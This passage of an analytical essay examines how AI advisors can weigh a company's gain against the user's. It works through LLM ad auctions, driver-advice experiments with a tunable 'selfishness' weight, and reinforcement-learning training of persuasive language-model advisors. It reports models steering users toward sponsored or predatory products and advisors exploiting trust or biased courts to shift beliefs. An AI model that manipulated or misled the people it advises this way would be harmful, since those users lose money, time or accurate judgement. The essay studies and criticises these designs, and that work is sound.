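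One reply to Lange is that the company's revenue benefits users too, because it pays for the advisor. Ji and colleagues model a monopoly platform that chooses the quality, advertising and price of each of its plans. With subscriptions alone, the platform in their main model gives nothing useful to the half of users who value quality least, because a good cheap plan would tempt subscribers on more expensive plans to switch to it. When the platform can also show ads, better answers increase its ad revenue, so it profits from serving some of these users.

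Other users lose because the plans with some advertising become worse than they would be under pure subscription. People on the ad-free plan then have a less attractive alternative, so the platform can charge them more for the same service. For one of the paper's numerical examples, its formulas imply that about 42% of users gain, 33% lose and 25% get nothing useful either way. Total losses are roughly four times total gains.

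Ji and colleagues prove that in their main model, the combined welfare of users and platform rises even when users as a whole lose. This is another form of the minority problem, because the platform's profit offsets the users' losses in the total. The model does include a floor for each user, since nobody accepts a plan that is worse for her than leaving the platform, but she can still end up worse off than she would be without advertising.

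Capping advertising can leave users better off than either banning it or leaving it unlimited. In another of their examples, users' total surplus is 0.032 with unlimited advertising, 0.042 with a ban and 0.049 with a cap at 78% of the maximum. But the best cap varies. When some users get no useful service, lowering the cap slightly from the maximum makes users as a group worse off.

This reply is a good argument for allowing advertising revenue, but a weaker one for letting that revenue shape advice. In the model, ads remove only part of an answer's usefulness, so an answer with ads is never worse than no answer. The model has no case like that of the trusting buyer who loses 65 in the shop. A company can also earn money from ads placed beside the advice. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), Microsoft separates paid ads in Copilot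 from the unsponsored response, while Google shows ads above and below its AI Overviews, and in some markets within them.

### Auctions that screen out advertisements

If ads enter the answer, the company can still exclude the worst ones. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (Han and Dai, 2026) proposes an auction in which advertisers bid for a place in each sentence and compete against unsponsored content. To enter, an ad must bid at least the value of that content divided by the ad's relevance.

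In their main test, a user asks what to visit in Hawaii. The unsponsored content has a relevance of 0.80, which their formula converts to a value of 2 × 0.80^0.8 = 1.67. Dividing by each ad's relevance gives the minimum bids for the first sentence:

| Advertiser | Relevance | Bid | Minimum bid | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TropicStay | 0.67 | 3 | 2.50 | Yes |
| SunWing | 0.62 | 3 | 2.70 | Yes |
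| WanderBite | 0.61 | 2 | 2.74 | No |
| GridPower | 0.59 | 1 | 2.84 | No |
| NovaSkin | 0.49 | 2 | 3.41 | No |

The screen keeps a skin care ad out of a travel answer. With sentence-by-sentence auctions, it also raised revenue per ad to 1.64, from 1.13 under an earlier design that puts an ad in every sentence. But it admitted fewer ads. Multiplying revenue per ad by the number of ads suggests that total revenue rose slightly in this version and fell by roughly 14% and 19% in two others, so the company may lose revenue by using the screen.

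The screen does not protect the user from an advertiser with enough money. NovaSkin would get in by bidding 3.42. The formula has no term for what happens to someone who buys the product, so a lender that profits enough from desperate borrowers could outbid the unsponsored content. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory loan 71% of the time when a sponsor offered one. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a follow-up on twelve models, reports that newer GPT models seem to have learned not to promote unneeded study tools but still promote predatory financial products.

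Other auction designs define welfare differently. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) includes platform revenue and user utility in its objective, which discourages advertising that makes the response worse. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps ads separate from the model's text and labels them, but defines "social welfare" as the combined gains of advertisers and the platform. An auction can therefore maximise this measure while making every user worse off. In the paper's survey of 48 people, 65% considered ads in chatbot responses unacceptable and 4% considered them acceptable.

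| Source | Company | Advertisers | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Profit | Not counted | Usefulness of the service minus its price |
| Han and Dai | Payments cancel out | Value of clicks | Relevance of the unsponsored content |
| Xu and colleagues | Counted | Counted | Not counted |
| Lange | Not counted | Not counted | Her interests, including freedom from conflicted judgement |

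Including advertisers' payoffs in the formula can hide a conflict of interest. In the flight example, the traveller pays $400 more for the sponsored ticket. If the two flights cost the same to run, the $400 is a transfer to the airlines and the platform, and total welfare is the same whichever flight she takes. A formula that adds up everyone's dollars therefore gives no reason to recommend the cheaper flight. For the same reason, the claim that an auction raises total welfare doesn't answer Lange's objection unless the user's own payoff is also shown separately.

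### Biased advice or a fee

In the shop example, the argument from revenue succeeds if, say, running the advisor costs 40. Full disclosure brings in only 30, so the company would shut the advisor down and the buyer would get 0. The designer could instead put the floor under the company's payoff, maximising the buyer's payoff as long as the company covers its costs. The advisor then recommends ten of the −0.5 products, earns 40 and leaves the buyer with 25.

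A fee would remove the conflict of interest. With full disclosure and a fee of 10, the company also breaks even, but the buyer keeps only 20. She would do better with the biased advice, because each bad recommendation lowers her payoff by 0.5 and earns the company 1, while a fee lowers her payoff by 1 for every 1 the company earns. An informed buyer might well prefer the biased advice, and banning it would probably protect no one.

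When commissions are small, the buyer instead does better by paying the advisor a fee. If the advisor earns 0.1 per sale and costs 4 to run, its commissions under full disclosure fall 1 short of its costs. The buyer keeps 29 if she pays a fee of 1, but only 25 if the advisor covers the gap with ten bad recommendations. A designer can compare these options before choosing any weight, either by calculation or by experiment, as with advisors for drivers.

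If a company offers both a biased and an unbiased advisor and lets users choose, it can have a reason to make the biased one worse. In Ji and colleagues' model, doing so lets the company charge more for the unbiased one.

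## Setting the weight: experiments with drivers

A company can choose the weight by testing different values on the people it advises. The most detailed experiments of this kind predate large language models, and the advice in them was just the name of a road or an air conditioning setting. In *Strategic Advice Provision in Repeated Human-Agent Interactions*, Azaria, Gal and colleagues built a "social agent for advice provision" and compared it with other advisors in tests with several hundred people. Azaria, Rabinovich and colleagues had presented a first version of the paper under the same title in 2012.

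In the main experiment, a driver chooses one of four roads to work each day. She wants a quick trip, while the advisor's goal is for her to use little fuel. The advisor has the day's travel time and fuel use for every road, but the driver does not. It recommends a road, she takes whichever she likes, and then she learns how long the trip took.

### A rule that adds minutes to litres

Each day, the social agent recommends the road with the lowest value of

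(1 − w) × travel time / average travel time + w × fuel use / average fuel use

Azaria and colleagues call w the agent's *selfishness*. It equals 1 − λ, so only the driver's time counts when w = 0, and only the advisor's fuel counts when w = 1.

Dividing by the averages lets the agent add minutes to litres and also sets an exchange rate between them. The four roads in the experiment average 68 minutes and 5.6 litres. If the agent divides by those figures, a selfishness of 0.58 makes one litre worth about 17 minutes of the driver's time. At 0.29, a litre is worth about 5 minutes.

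On one day of the experiment, an agent with a selfishness of 0.58 could recommend a road that took 43 minutes and 3 litres or one that took 18 minutes and 4.19 litres:

- Slow road: 0.42 × 43/68 + 0.58 × 3/5.6 = 0.58
- Fast road: 0.42 × 18/68 + 0.58 × 4.19/5.6 = 0.55

The advisor recommended the fast road, and the driver took it. The next day it recommended a road that took 31 minutes and used only 1.6 litres of fuel, and she accepted again.

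The rule takes no account of earlier days, even though this looks like a favour followed by a request for one in return. Under the same road conditions, the rule gives the same advice to a driver who has followed its advice for weeks and to one who has always ignored it. The effect of today's advice on tomorrow's trust matters only when the designer chooses w.

### A simulated driver with a memory

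To choose w, the researchers needed a model of how drivers respond to good and bad advice. Their model gives the driver five options, which are the four roads and "do what the advisor recommends". For each option, it adds up the travel times she remembers and gives older trips less weight:

remembered cost = sum of (travel time / (δ × days since the trip))

Here δ is a constant. Yesterday's trip counts ten times as much as one from ten days ago, but a trip from ten days ago counts only slightly more than one from eleven days ago. Economists call this pattern *hyperbolic discounting*. The model fills in a default time for an option on days when she did not use it.

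The driver's choice is also noisy. Each option has a pull of e^(−k × remembered cost), where k sets how strongly past costs affect her. Her chance of taking the recommended road is the sum of that road's pull and the pull of following the advice, divided by the total of all five pulls.

Suppose each of the four roads has a pull of 1 and the advice has a pull of 2. The driver then takes the recommended road with probability (1 + 2)/6, or 50%. If a few slow trips reduce the pull of the advice to 0.5, the probability drops to 1.5/4.5, or 33%. If she ignored the advice completely, she would still take the recommended road 25% of the time by chance.

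Azaria and colleagues compared this model with others on 2,250 choices by 90 people, who had received selfish advice, advice that was best for them, or none. The model predicted their choices better than one in which drivers remember only the last seven trips and one in which they weigh all past trips equally. It did only slightly better than a model with a steadier rate of forgetting.

The researchers then tried selfishness values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, simulating 10,000 drivers for each. Every trip had a 4% chance of being the last, so a driver made 25 trips on average. They picked 0.58, which gave the lowest average fuel use. They did not compare the drivers' travel time.

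They repeated the search with a different simulated driver, who usually takes the option with the best record so far and occasionally tries one at random. This gave a selfishness of only 0.29, probably because such a driver responds more reliably to bad advice, so the advisor has to offer her more to keep her listening.

When the advisor tuned the weight for its own benefit, only one of the two simulated groups of drivers got shorter trips. For the drivers with fading memories, the tuned advice cut fuel use from 6.30 litres to 5.52 but lengthened the average trip from 63.0 minutes to 64.5. For the drivers who stuck to the best record, it cut fuel use from 7.10 litres to 6.43 and shortened the average trip from 57.7 minutes to 55.8. The company had the same goal in both cases, but the second group got better advice because poor advice would have hurt the company more.

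### Results with people choosing roads

Azaria and colleagues recruited 123 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk for the road experiment. Participants got 12 cents plus a bonus of 5 to 50 cents, which paid more for shorter average trips. They knew the advisor had a different goal from theirs, and they could look up all their earlier trips and the advice they had received.

| Advisor | Selfishness | Fuel (litres) | Travel time (minutes) | Acceptance rate |
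|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | – | 6.20 | 64 | – |
| Best road for the driver | 0 | 6.44 | 56.6 | 63.6% |
| Social agent, lower weight | 0.29 | 5.76 | 56.6 | 70.8% |
| Social agent, higher weight | 0.58 | 5.08 | 64.8 | 52.6% |
| Fully selfish | 1 | 5.88 | 64.32 | 31.0% |
| Planner | – | 5.35 | 67.1 | 52.2% |

The fully selfish advisor saved only 0.32 litres compared with giving no advice, because drivers mostly ignored it. They accepted its advice 31% of the time, not far above the 25% that random choices among four roads would produce.

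With a selfishness of 0.29, the social agent did better for both sides than either silence or the fully selfish advisor. Compared with silence, it reduced fuel use by 7% and saved the driver more than seven minutes per trip. Its drivers were as fast as those who always heard which road was quickest, and they used less fuel.

The advisor with a selfishness of 0.58 saved the most fuel, 18% compared with giving no advice, and the difference from every other advisor was statistically significant. However, drivers' trips took 0.8 minutes longer than without advice. Raising the selfishness from 0.29 to 0.58 saved another 0.68 litres per trip but made the trip 8.2 minutes longer.

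The planner used the same model of the driver but looked ahead from each day's situation to choose the advice with the best long-run result. An exact solution was infeasible, so it simulated possible futures in which its own later advice was random. It saved less fuel than the simple weighted rule and gave drivers the longest trips of any method. Looking ahead with an imperfect model of people also gave no advantage in the hotel game, where always showing the highest review led to more sales than the trained expert's choices.

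Surprisingly, drivers followed the advisor with a selfishness of 0.29 more often than the one that always recommended their quickest road. Azaria and colleagues suggest that the second advisor's advice may have seemed too good to be true, coming from an advisor whose goals differed from the drivers'. They did not test this explanation. The difference could also be due to chance, and they do not report how many participants had each advisor.

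The table is stronger evidence for some concern for the driver than for any exact weight. The experiments with people tested only two values between 0 and 1, and a value such as 0.4 might have suited both sides better than 0.58. The setting also made mutual gains more likely. In the simulations, the researchers drew each road's daily travel time and fuel use independently, so an unusually quick road could also be unusually economical. If quick trips always used more fuel, such roads would be rarer.

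### When drivers already know what they need

The second experiment had much less room for mutual gain. Azaria and colleagues asked 272 people to set the air conditioning in an imaginary electric car to a power level from 1 to 10, over 25 rounds. Participants saw how hot the car was and received the advisor's suggestion. Their score was twice their comfort minus the power level, and comfort rose with power and fell with heat. The advisor's cost was the power level.

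This time people could follow a suggestion partially, for example by choosing 5 after a suggestion of 3. The researchers therefore modelled trust as a number between 0 and 1, which rises when the driver remembers doing better with the advice than without it. The higher her trust, the closer she moves to the suggested level. The best-fitting version also assumed that she learns over time how each setting will feel.

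| Advisor | Power level | User's score | Followed exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 5.20 | 12.29 | – |
| Best level for the user | 5.20 | 12.67 | 36.7% |
| Social agent | 3.95 | 11.02 | 34.5% |
| Fully selfish | 4.44 | 11.26 | 19.5% |
| Planner | 4.36 | 11.65 | 33.8% |

The social agent cut energy use by 24% compared with silence, significantly more than any other advisor, but it lowered users' scores by about 10%. Its users even scored slightly lower than those with the fully selfish advisor, which always suggested level 1. Users mostly ignored that suggestion because it was so extreme, but the social agent's suggestions were moderate enough for them to follow.

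The two experiments had different results largely because the advisor had more useful information to give in one than in the other. Drivers choosing a road took 64 minutes without advice and 56.6 minutes when told which road was quickest. That difference of more than seven minutes let the advisor save fuel and still shorten the trip. In the air conditioning experiment, people could see the heat and learn from experience, and even the best possible advice raised their score by only 0.38. An advisor that can help the user so little can save much energy only by making the user less comfortable.

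A designer could have found this out before building the agent by comparing the silent advisor with the one that gave the best advice for the user. A low score for the selfish advisor would not have been enough warning, because the social agent did better for the company and worse for the user.

### The same rule in a real car

In both earlier experiments, the agent knew the user's exact payoff from each option. In *Adaptive Advice in Automobile Climate Control Systems*, Rosenfeld, Azaria and colleagues (2015) tested the rule with an agent that lacked this information. They put 45 people in a Chevrolet Volt in a garage at 35 to 37 degrees Celsius for three ten-minute sessions, with a driving game on a phone to keep them busy. Fifteen got advice from a social agent, fifteen from a planner and fifteen got none.

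The researchers could not observe comfort, so they replaced it with the predicted probability that the driver would accept a suggestion. The social agent maximised

(1 − w) × probability of acceptance − w × energy use

A driver tried out a suggestion by pressing a "Go Eco-Friendly" button. If she did nothing for the next ten seconds, the system recorded an acceptance. It therefore also counted drivers as comfortable with the suggestion when they were too busy with the game to object.

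Compared with no advice, the planner reduced energy use by 33%, while the social agent reduced it by only 5%, which was not statistically significant. On average, the social agent's suggestions would have cut energy use by more than the planner's (33.7% compared with 23.1%), but drivers tried only 64% of them, compared with 84% of the planner's. Drivers' interest in the social agent also fell with each session, from 67% to 65% and then 59%.

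Rosenfeld and colleagues attribute the poor result to the social agent's aggressive suggestions, and note that their proxy may explain why the planner did better this time. Another possible explanation is that the planner accounted for how each suggestion would affect the driver's response to later ones, and the social agent did not. With 15 people per advisor, the experiment cannot separate these explanations, but it does show that the weighted rule's success in the earlier tests may not carry over to a product that has to estimate the user's payoff. The researchers report no measure of comfort, so it is unclear whether the planner's 33% saving was also good for drivers.

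### Concern as a means and concern as an end

The user's payoff can be part of the rule that selects each piece of advice, the test that selects the weight, or both. In the social agent, it is part of the rule only. Azaria and colleagues chose the weight by fuel use alone, and they write that the agent considered the user's satisfaction as "a means to an end". This concern for the user is *instrumental*. If the concern were *intrinsic*, the designer would also count the user's payoff when comparing weights, even if serving her better earned the company nothing.

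The road results show how this could change the choice. A designer who cared only about fuel would choose a selfishness of 0.58, which lowers fuel use by 18.1% compared with silence, over 0.29, which lowers it by 7.1%. But 0.58 also raises travel time by 1.3%, while 0.29 lowers it by 11.6%. A designer who gave fuel and time equal importance and added the percentage changes would choose 0.29, for a total reduction of 18.7 rather than 16.8.

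An advisor with only instrumental concern has no reason to be considerate to someone it will never meet again. In the trust model, the driver's first choice cannot depend on the quality of the advice, because she hasn't experienced it yet. If there is only one trip, a selfishness of 1 is therefore best for the advisor.

*Strategic Information Disclosure to People with Multiple Alternatives* (Azaria, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2011), an earlier paper from the same group, studies such an advisor in a single interaction with a driver. A traffic centre gives the driver true but incomplete information about three roads, two of which charge a toll. The centre commits to a disclosure rule, and the driver sees how likely each traffic situation is given the message. She earns $23 in game money for reaching a meeting on time and loses $1 for every minute she is late. The centre's payoff depends on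 which road she takes and the traffic on it.

One version of the centre assumed that drivers would maximise their earnings. Another learned from the choices of 166 earlier participants, who paid attention to tolls and traffic but almost ignored how much time they had. In the main comparison, the centre scored a point if the driver took the most expensive of the roads with the least traffic. The version that learned from people scored 0.58 points per driver, and the other scored 0.28. Drivers earned $19.94 and $20.42 respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant.

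Azaria, Rabinovich and colleagues (2013) repeated the comparison in a longer article of the same title, with a centre that was itself unsure about the traffic. The version that had learned from people modelled drivers better and again scored higher for the centre, with 0.431 points against 0.319, but this time its drivers earned significantly less, $19.00 compared with $21.20.

The researchers did not consider this a great concern in practice, because a centre that wanted drivers to do well could add their payoff to its own. That is true, but in a single meeting only regulation or its reputation among other drivers would give the centre a reason to want this.

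### How the length of the relationship matters

Azaria and colleagues expect an advisor to give more weight to the user's payoff if it expects to deal with her for longer. They did not test this by varying the number of trips, but a hypothetical example shows why such a shift is plausible and where it would stop. In this example, a driver follows any advice 60% of the time on her first trip, and after that her acceptance rate depends on the kind of advice she gets.

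| Advice | Litres saved when followed | Acceptance on later trips | Saved over 1 trip | Over 2 trips | Over 25 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 20% | 1.8 | 2.4 | 16.2 |
| Mixed | 2 | 60% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 30 |
| Considerate | 1 | 70% | 0.6 | 1.3 | 17.4 |

For one trip, the company does best with selfish advice. With two trips, selfish and mixed advice are equally good for it, and with more trips mixed advice is better. The company never chooses considerate advice, however long the relationship lasts, because the extra trust doesn't make up for the litre it gives away on each trip.

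A long relationship therefore protects the user only as far as her trust responds to how the advisor treats her. In the air conditioning experiment, the social agent left people worse off even with full feedback over 25 rounds. Where users never learn how the advice turned out, as with the fitness tracker, even years of use may not protect them.

The company could also set a separate weight for each user. If it tuned these weights for its own payoff, the advisor would be most selfish towards people who kept following bad advice and would give better advice to sceptical people. Azaria and colleagues suggest learning each person's habits and preferences, but warn that a user could feel manipulated if the weights visibly changed with how often she accepted advice. Changing them without her noticing would be even more objectionable.

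### Who else could set the weight

Someone other than the company's revenue team could choose the weight, provided they have a test that considers how well users do. For example, an independent reviewer could require that users do at least as well as they would without advice, and let the company choose any weight that meets this requirement.

In the road experiment, this test would set a limit of 64 minutes. A selfishness of 0.29 passes easily. A selfishness of 0.58 fails by 0.8 minutes, which could be chance, so the reviewer would need a larger trial or a stated margin. In the air conditioning experiment, the minimum score would be 12.29. Only the advisor that always suggested the best level for the user meets it, and that advisor saved almost no energy. To save energy there without leaving users worse off, the company would have to compensate them, for example with a discount on charging.

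A public authority could instead set the exchange rate from outside prices. If a litre of fuel is worth $1.50 and an hour of the driver's time is worth $15, a litre is worth six minutes, which corresponds to a selfishness of about 0.33. A selfishness of 0.58 implies that the driver's time is worth only about $5 an hour. The authority would have to decide whether to add the cost of pollution to the price of fuel, which would justify a higher selfishness. Reducing pollution is a more defensible reason for slower trips than the company's savings, but the driver still loses the time.

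The authority could also ask travellers what they would accept. *Assessing traveler compliance with the social optimum* describes a survey in which people chose between routes on a real road network, some of which took longer but reduced congestion or emissions. People were less willing to take these routes as the extra travel time rose. A planner can use such answers to estimate how many minutes a given share of travellers would give up. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the results suggest that how the recommendation is presented also affects how many people would follow it.

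Finally, the driver can decide for herself. Google's navigation app shows the most fuel-efficient route alongside the fastest one, with the difference in fuel and time, and lets drivers switch off the preference for fuel-efficient routes. For companies that build on its routing service, Google's *Get an eco-friendly route* describes a limit on the driver's loss. The service returns the fuel-efficient route if it takes about as long as the default one, and otherwise shows the relative savings so that people can compare.

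This is easier when the driver pays for the fuel, because she has a reason to save it. If only the advisor benefits, most drivers would presumably set the weight on the advisor's payoff to zero when asked. The company would have to offer them something in return, such as a lower price for the service, and they could judge whether the offer was worth the slower trips.

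## Training the advisor on a joint objective

Azaria and colleagues' advisor only had to name a road, so a short formula could choose its advice. An advisor that writes its own sentences has far too many possible messages for that. Its designer can instead let it practise: the advisor talks to decision makers, gets a score for each conversation, and shifts towards whatever scores well. This is *reinforcement learning*. For a joint objective it has four steps:

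1. Collect or build decision makers for the advisor to practise on. Training takes thousands of conversations, so most of them have to be simulated people.
2. Define the reward, which is the score, so that it counts both payoffs.
3. Train the advisor to raise its average reward.
4. Test it on people who had no part in the training.

### A camera seller with two goals

The procedure is older than large language models. *Reinforcement Learning of Cooperative Persuasive Dialogue Policies using Framing* (Hiraoka, Neubig and colleagues, 2014) applied it to a salesperson in a camera shop. The shop stocks five cameras, and the salesperson always tries to sell camera A, whichever one the customer prefers.

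The researchers started from 34 role-played conversations between three experienced salespeople and 19 customers. From these they built a simulated customer, which predicts how a person would answer each move and whether she now believes that a camera has the feature she cares about most. The reward at every turn was

(customer satisfaction + persuasion success + naturalness) / 3

Persuasion success is 1 if the customer chooses camera A and 0 otherwise. Naturalness measures how closely the conversation resembles the recorded ones. A simulated customer can't fill in a questionnaire, so a statistical model estimated the customer's satisfaction and final choice from features of the conversation.

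The researchers trained the system on 10,000 simulated conversations. It had 13 possible moves, such as asking a question or praising camera A in emotionally charged words, which they call *framing*. They also trained a version that could not use framing. Thirteen people then talked to both versions, a third that chose moves at random, and a fourth whose moves a researcher picked. A human operator turned each move into a sentence.

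The version with framing earned about as much reward as the researcher did, and more than the other two. The version without framing had done well in simulation, but with people it did no better than random moves. People were also less satisfied than in the simulation and chose camera A more often.

Hiraoka and colleagues attribute this to having few recorded conversations and to estimating satisfaction turn by turn with a model fitted to whole conversations. The satisfaction model also used only two features, how often the system asked questions and how often it made offers or promises, and a system can do both more often without helping anyone. Even the real ratings were given before anyone had taken a photograph, so they had the usual faults of immediate ratings. The experiment is early evidence that a single reward can improve both satisfaction and sales, but it doesn't show whether the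 customers chose the right camera.

### The recipe for language models

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used language models for both roles. The advisor was Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. The decision maker was the larger Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers kept fixed throughout. About 2,700 claims on disputed topics, mostly from debate websites, served as training cases. Each case went as follows:

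1. The decision maker has an initial stance on the claim, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).
2. The advisor writes a message in favour of the claim.
3. The decision maker reads it and picks a stance again.
4. The advisor's reward is its payoff from the new stance minus the payoff it could expect without the message.
5. The training algorithm makes well-rewarded messages more likely.

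The researchers tried two algorithms for the last step. GRPO has the advisor write several messages for the same case and favours those that score above the group's average. PPO compares each message's reward with a second model's forecast of it. Both runs included a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

The table gives the average shift in stance towards the claim for the version trained with PPO. GRPO gave similar results.

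| Decision maker | One message, untrained | One message, trained | Three rounds, untrained | Three rounds, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.21 | 1.45 | 1.34 | 1.67 |

The trained advisor's improvement carried over to two models it had not been trained with. It still did far worse than DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that shifted the Llama decision maker by 1.27 points in three rounds without such training. The choice of decision maker mattered more than the training. A single message from the untrained advisor shifted Mistral by more than a point but had no effect on Llama, so a designer who uses only one decision maker may badly misjudge the advisor's influence on others.

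Forty-five people read 149 conversations in which DeepSeek-R1 was the advisor, and they judged the decision maker's reactions mostly reasonable. This supports using Llama as a stand-in for people but doesn't show how the trained advisor would affect them.

The reward leaves out the decision maker's payoff, which is hard to add because these training cases are disputed claims with no agreed right answer. A joint reward needs cases with a known best choice, such as the shop products or the hotels with hidden scores.

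### Adding the decision maker to the reward

Let *a* be the advisor's gain from a message and *b* the decision maker's gain, both compared with what would have happened without advice. The recipe above rewards *a* alone. A weighted sum rewards

(1 − λ)*a* + λ*b*

Suppose the shop's advisor writes four pitches for a product worth −2 to the buyer, and the simulated buyer buys after two of them. If only sales count, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and GRPO makes the two successful pitches more likely. Training on the joint objective only requires changing the reward. If the shop's and the buyer's payoffs each have a weight of 0.5, each sale earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 and each refusal earns 0. The average is −0.25, so GRPO now makes the two unsuccessful pitches more likely.

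A floor takes one more step. The reward becomes

*a* + μ(*b* − *f*)

where *f* is the least the decision maker should gain on average and μ sets the size of the penalty for falling short. After each round of training, the designer adjusts the penalty:

new μ = old μ + step size × (*f* − average *b*), but never less than 0

This is the Lagrangian method mentioned earlier, which is widely used in constrained reinforcement learning (*Transparent Tagging for Strategic Social Nudges on User-Generated Misinformation*, 2024).

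In the shop, selling a −0.5 product adds 1 − 0.5μ to the reward, so the advisor sells it while μ is below 2. It sells a −2 product only while μ is below 0.5. The next table uses a floor of 20 for the whole shop and a step size of 0.03. It assumes the buyer follows every recommendation and the advisor learns its best response in each round.

| Round | μ | Products recommended | Advisor | Buyer | Next μ |
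|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | −65 | 2.55 |
| 2 | 2.55 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 1.95 | 60 | 60 | 15 | 2.10 |
| 5 | 2.10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 1.80 |
| 6 | 1.80 | 60 | 60 | 15 | 1.95 |

From then on, rounds 4 to 6 repeat. Over those three rounds the buyer averages exactly 20 and the advisor 50, as the floor formula predicts. But the company will release only one advisor, and if it saves the one from round 6, the buyer gets 15. Smaller steps would not help, because the optimum of a weighted sum still jumps from one corner to the next. The designer has to check that the saved version itself meets the floor, or split customers between the two versions.

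### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published work from 2022 to 2026 appears to have trained an advisor in a persuasion game on both payoffs, though something may exist under another name. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) comes closest. It develops a training method for a self-interested advisor and remarks that the advisor could instead be trained on the sum of both sides' rewards.

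Two other papers study related problems. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trains models to reach mutually beneficial outcomes without being exploited, but in games such as negotiation rather than in advice. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) considers a hypothetical recommendation kiosk in a food court and adjusts how strongly the kiosk promotes each restaurant, aiming to maximize the sum of advertisers' value and user satisfaction. Stronger promotion can lower that sum by annoying the user.

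Training on one side's payoff is now routine. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) rewarded sellers only for their own share of a deal. The largest model, with 31 billion parameters, gained 0.078 on a scale from −0.3 to 1. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a seller rewarded for extracting surplus from buyers raised its score from −0.329 to 0.407, overtaking GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 scored 0.309, partly because it accepted poor offers.

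The hotel game has everything the missing experiment needs. The designer knows all seven scores, so the reward for an accepted hotel could be

(1 − λ) × 1 + λ × (mean score − 8)

and 0 for a refused one. At a weight of 0.5, the expert would still want to sell any hotel with a mean above 7. At 0.8, the limit would rise to 7.75.

### Decision makers who reason differently

The buyer in the floor example believes everything. Real people vary, and an advisor trained on one kind of person may fail with another. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether variety in training helps.

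Their cases come from 1,102 trials at the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. The advisor plays the prosecution and decides how to present the evidence over three rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini plays the court, with instructions to revise its belief in the defendant's guilt by a particular rule. Suppose the court starts at 50% and hears evidence that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty:

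- A court that follows Bayes' rule moves to 80%.
- A conservative court that goes only half as far moves to 65%.
- A court that overreacts, squaring the strength of the evidence, moves to 94%.

Other simulated courts discounted evidence against the conclusion they favoured, or gave extra credit to evidence that made a coherent story.

The researchers trained three small models as advisors twice, once against only Bayesian courts and once against a mixture of courts. The reward was the court's final belief in guilt minus its initial belief. They then tested the advisors on a mixture of courts and on courts whose reasoning they had fitted to real verdicts from 446 court sessions.

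| Advisor | Untrained, mixed courts | Bayesian training, mixed courts | Mixed training, mixed courts | Bayesian training, fitted courts | Mixed training, fitted courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.286 | 0.406 | 0.455 | 0.257 | 0.440 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.348 | 0.397 | 0.443 | 0.204 | 0.344 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.361 | 0.445 | 0.456 | 0.419 | 0.390 |

Mixed training helped all three advisors with mixed courts, though Mistral only slightly. With the fitted courts, it helped Llama and Qwen a great deal but left Mistral a little worse off. Varied training therefore looks worthwhile, but it isn't guaranteed to help, either in practice or in theory. Cheng and colleagues cite a proof that no rule in a broad class of belief-updating rules is best for the advisor in every persuasion problem.

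Rewarding an advisor for average belief change is troubling. If a court starts with the right odds, understands how the prosecution selects its evidence and follows Bayes' rule, its belief can't rise on average. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's trial, the judge's belief in guilt goes from 30% to 50% in six cases out of ten and to zero in the other four, which averages 30%. An advisor that raises belief on average is either correcting odds that were too low or exploiting a court that doesn't allow for the selection. The Mistral advisor trained on Bayesian courts raised their belief by 0.500 on average, which from a starting point of 50% means certainty of guilt in practically every case.

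A joint reward would also count correct verdicts as a payoff to the court, but the Old Bailey's records show only what the jury decided, not whether the defendant was guilty. Where the truth is known and the decision makers vary, the designer could measure *b* separately for each type of decision maker and set a minimum for each.

The same study describes a way to build such decision makers that takes fewer resources. Large models can follow a belief-updating rule from a written instruction. Small models tend to fail at this, but training them to match the rule's answer reduced their errors by about a quarter. Five out of seven models matched real court verdicts more often when given an equation fitted to the court session than when given a written description of the judge's character. The best, Claude Sonnet 4, matched 80% of verdicts with the equation, up from 71% with the description.

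### Solving the game with prompts

A designer can also leave the model as it is and search for good instructions. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, did this for games such as one about recommendation letters. A third of a professor's students are strong. An employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 for every hire. Language models play both roles, and the search goes like this:

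1. Each side starts with one prompt, for example an instruction about the tone of the letter.
2. The models play out every pair of prompts, which gives a table of average payoffs.
3. A solver finds a mixture of prompts for each side such that neither could gain by switching to another prompt in the table.
4. A language model invents a better prompt for each side against that mixture. The new prompts join the table and the search repeats until there are no improvements left to find.

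To imitate commitment, the researchers show the employer the parts of the professor's prompt that shape the letters. They also apply a penalty when the employer would do better by ignoring a letter's advice. After ten rounds of search, the amount a side could gain by changing its strategy had fallen to about 0.1.

The penalty protects the employer very little, although it looks like a floor. In theory, the professor does best by recommending every strong student and half of the weak ones. The employer then hires as many weak students as strong ones and gains nothing, so an accurate solver will reach the same one-sided result as the trial. A joint objective has to change the professor's payoff. With a weighted sum, the letters become honest once λ is above one half, as the prosecutor's evidence does. With a floor of 1/6 for the employer, the professor could recommend a quarter of the weak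 students and would get 1/2 instead of 2/3.

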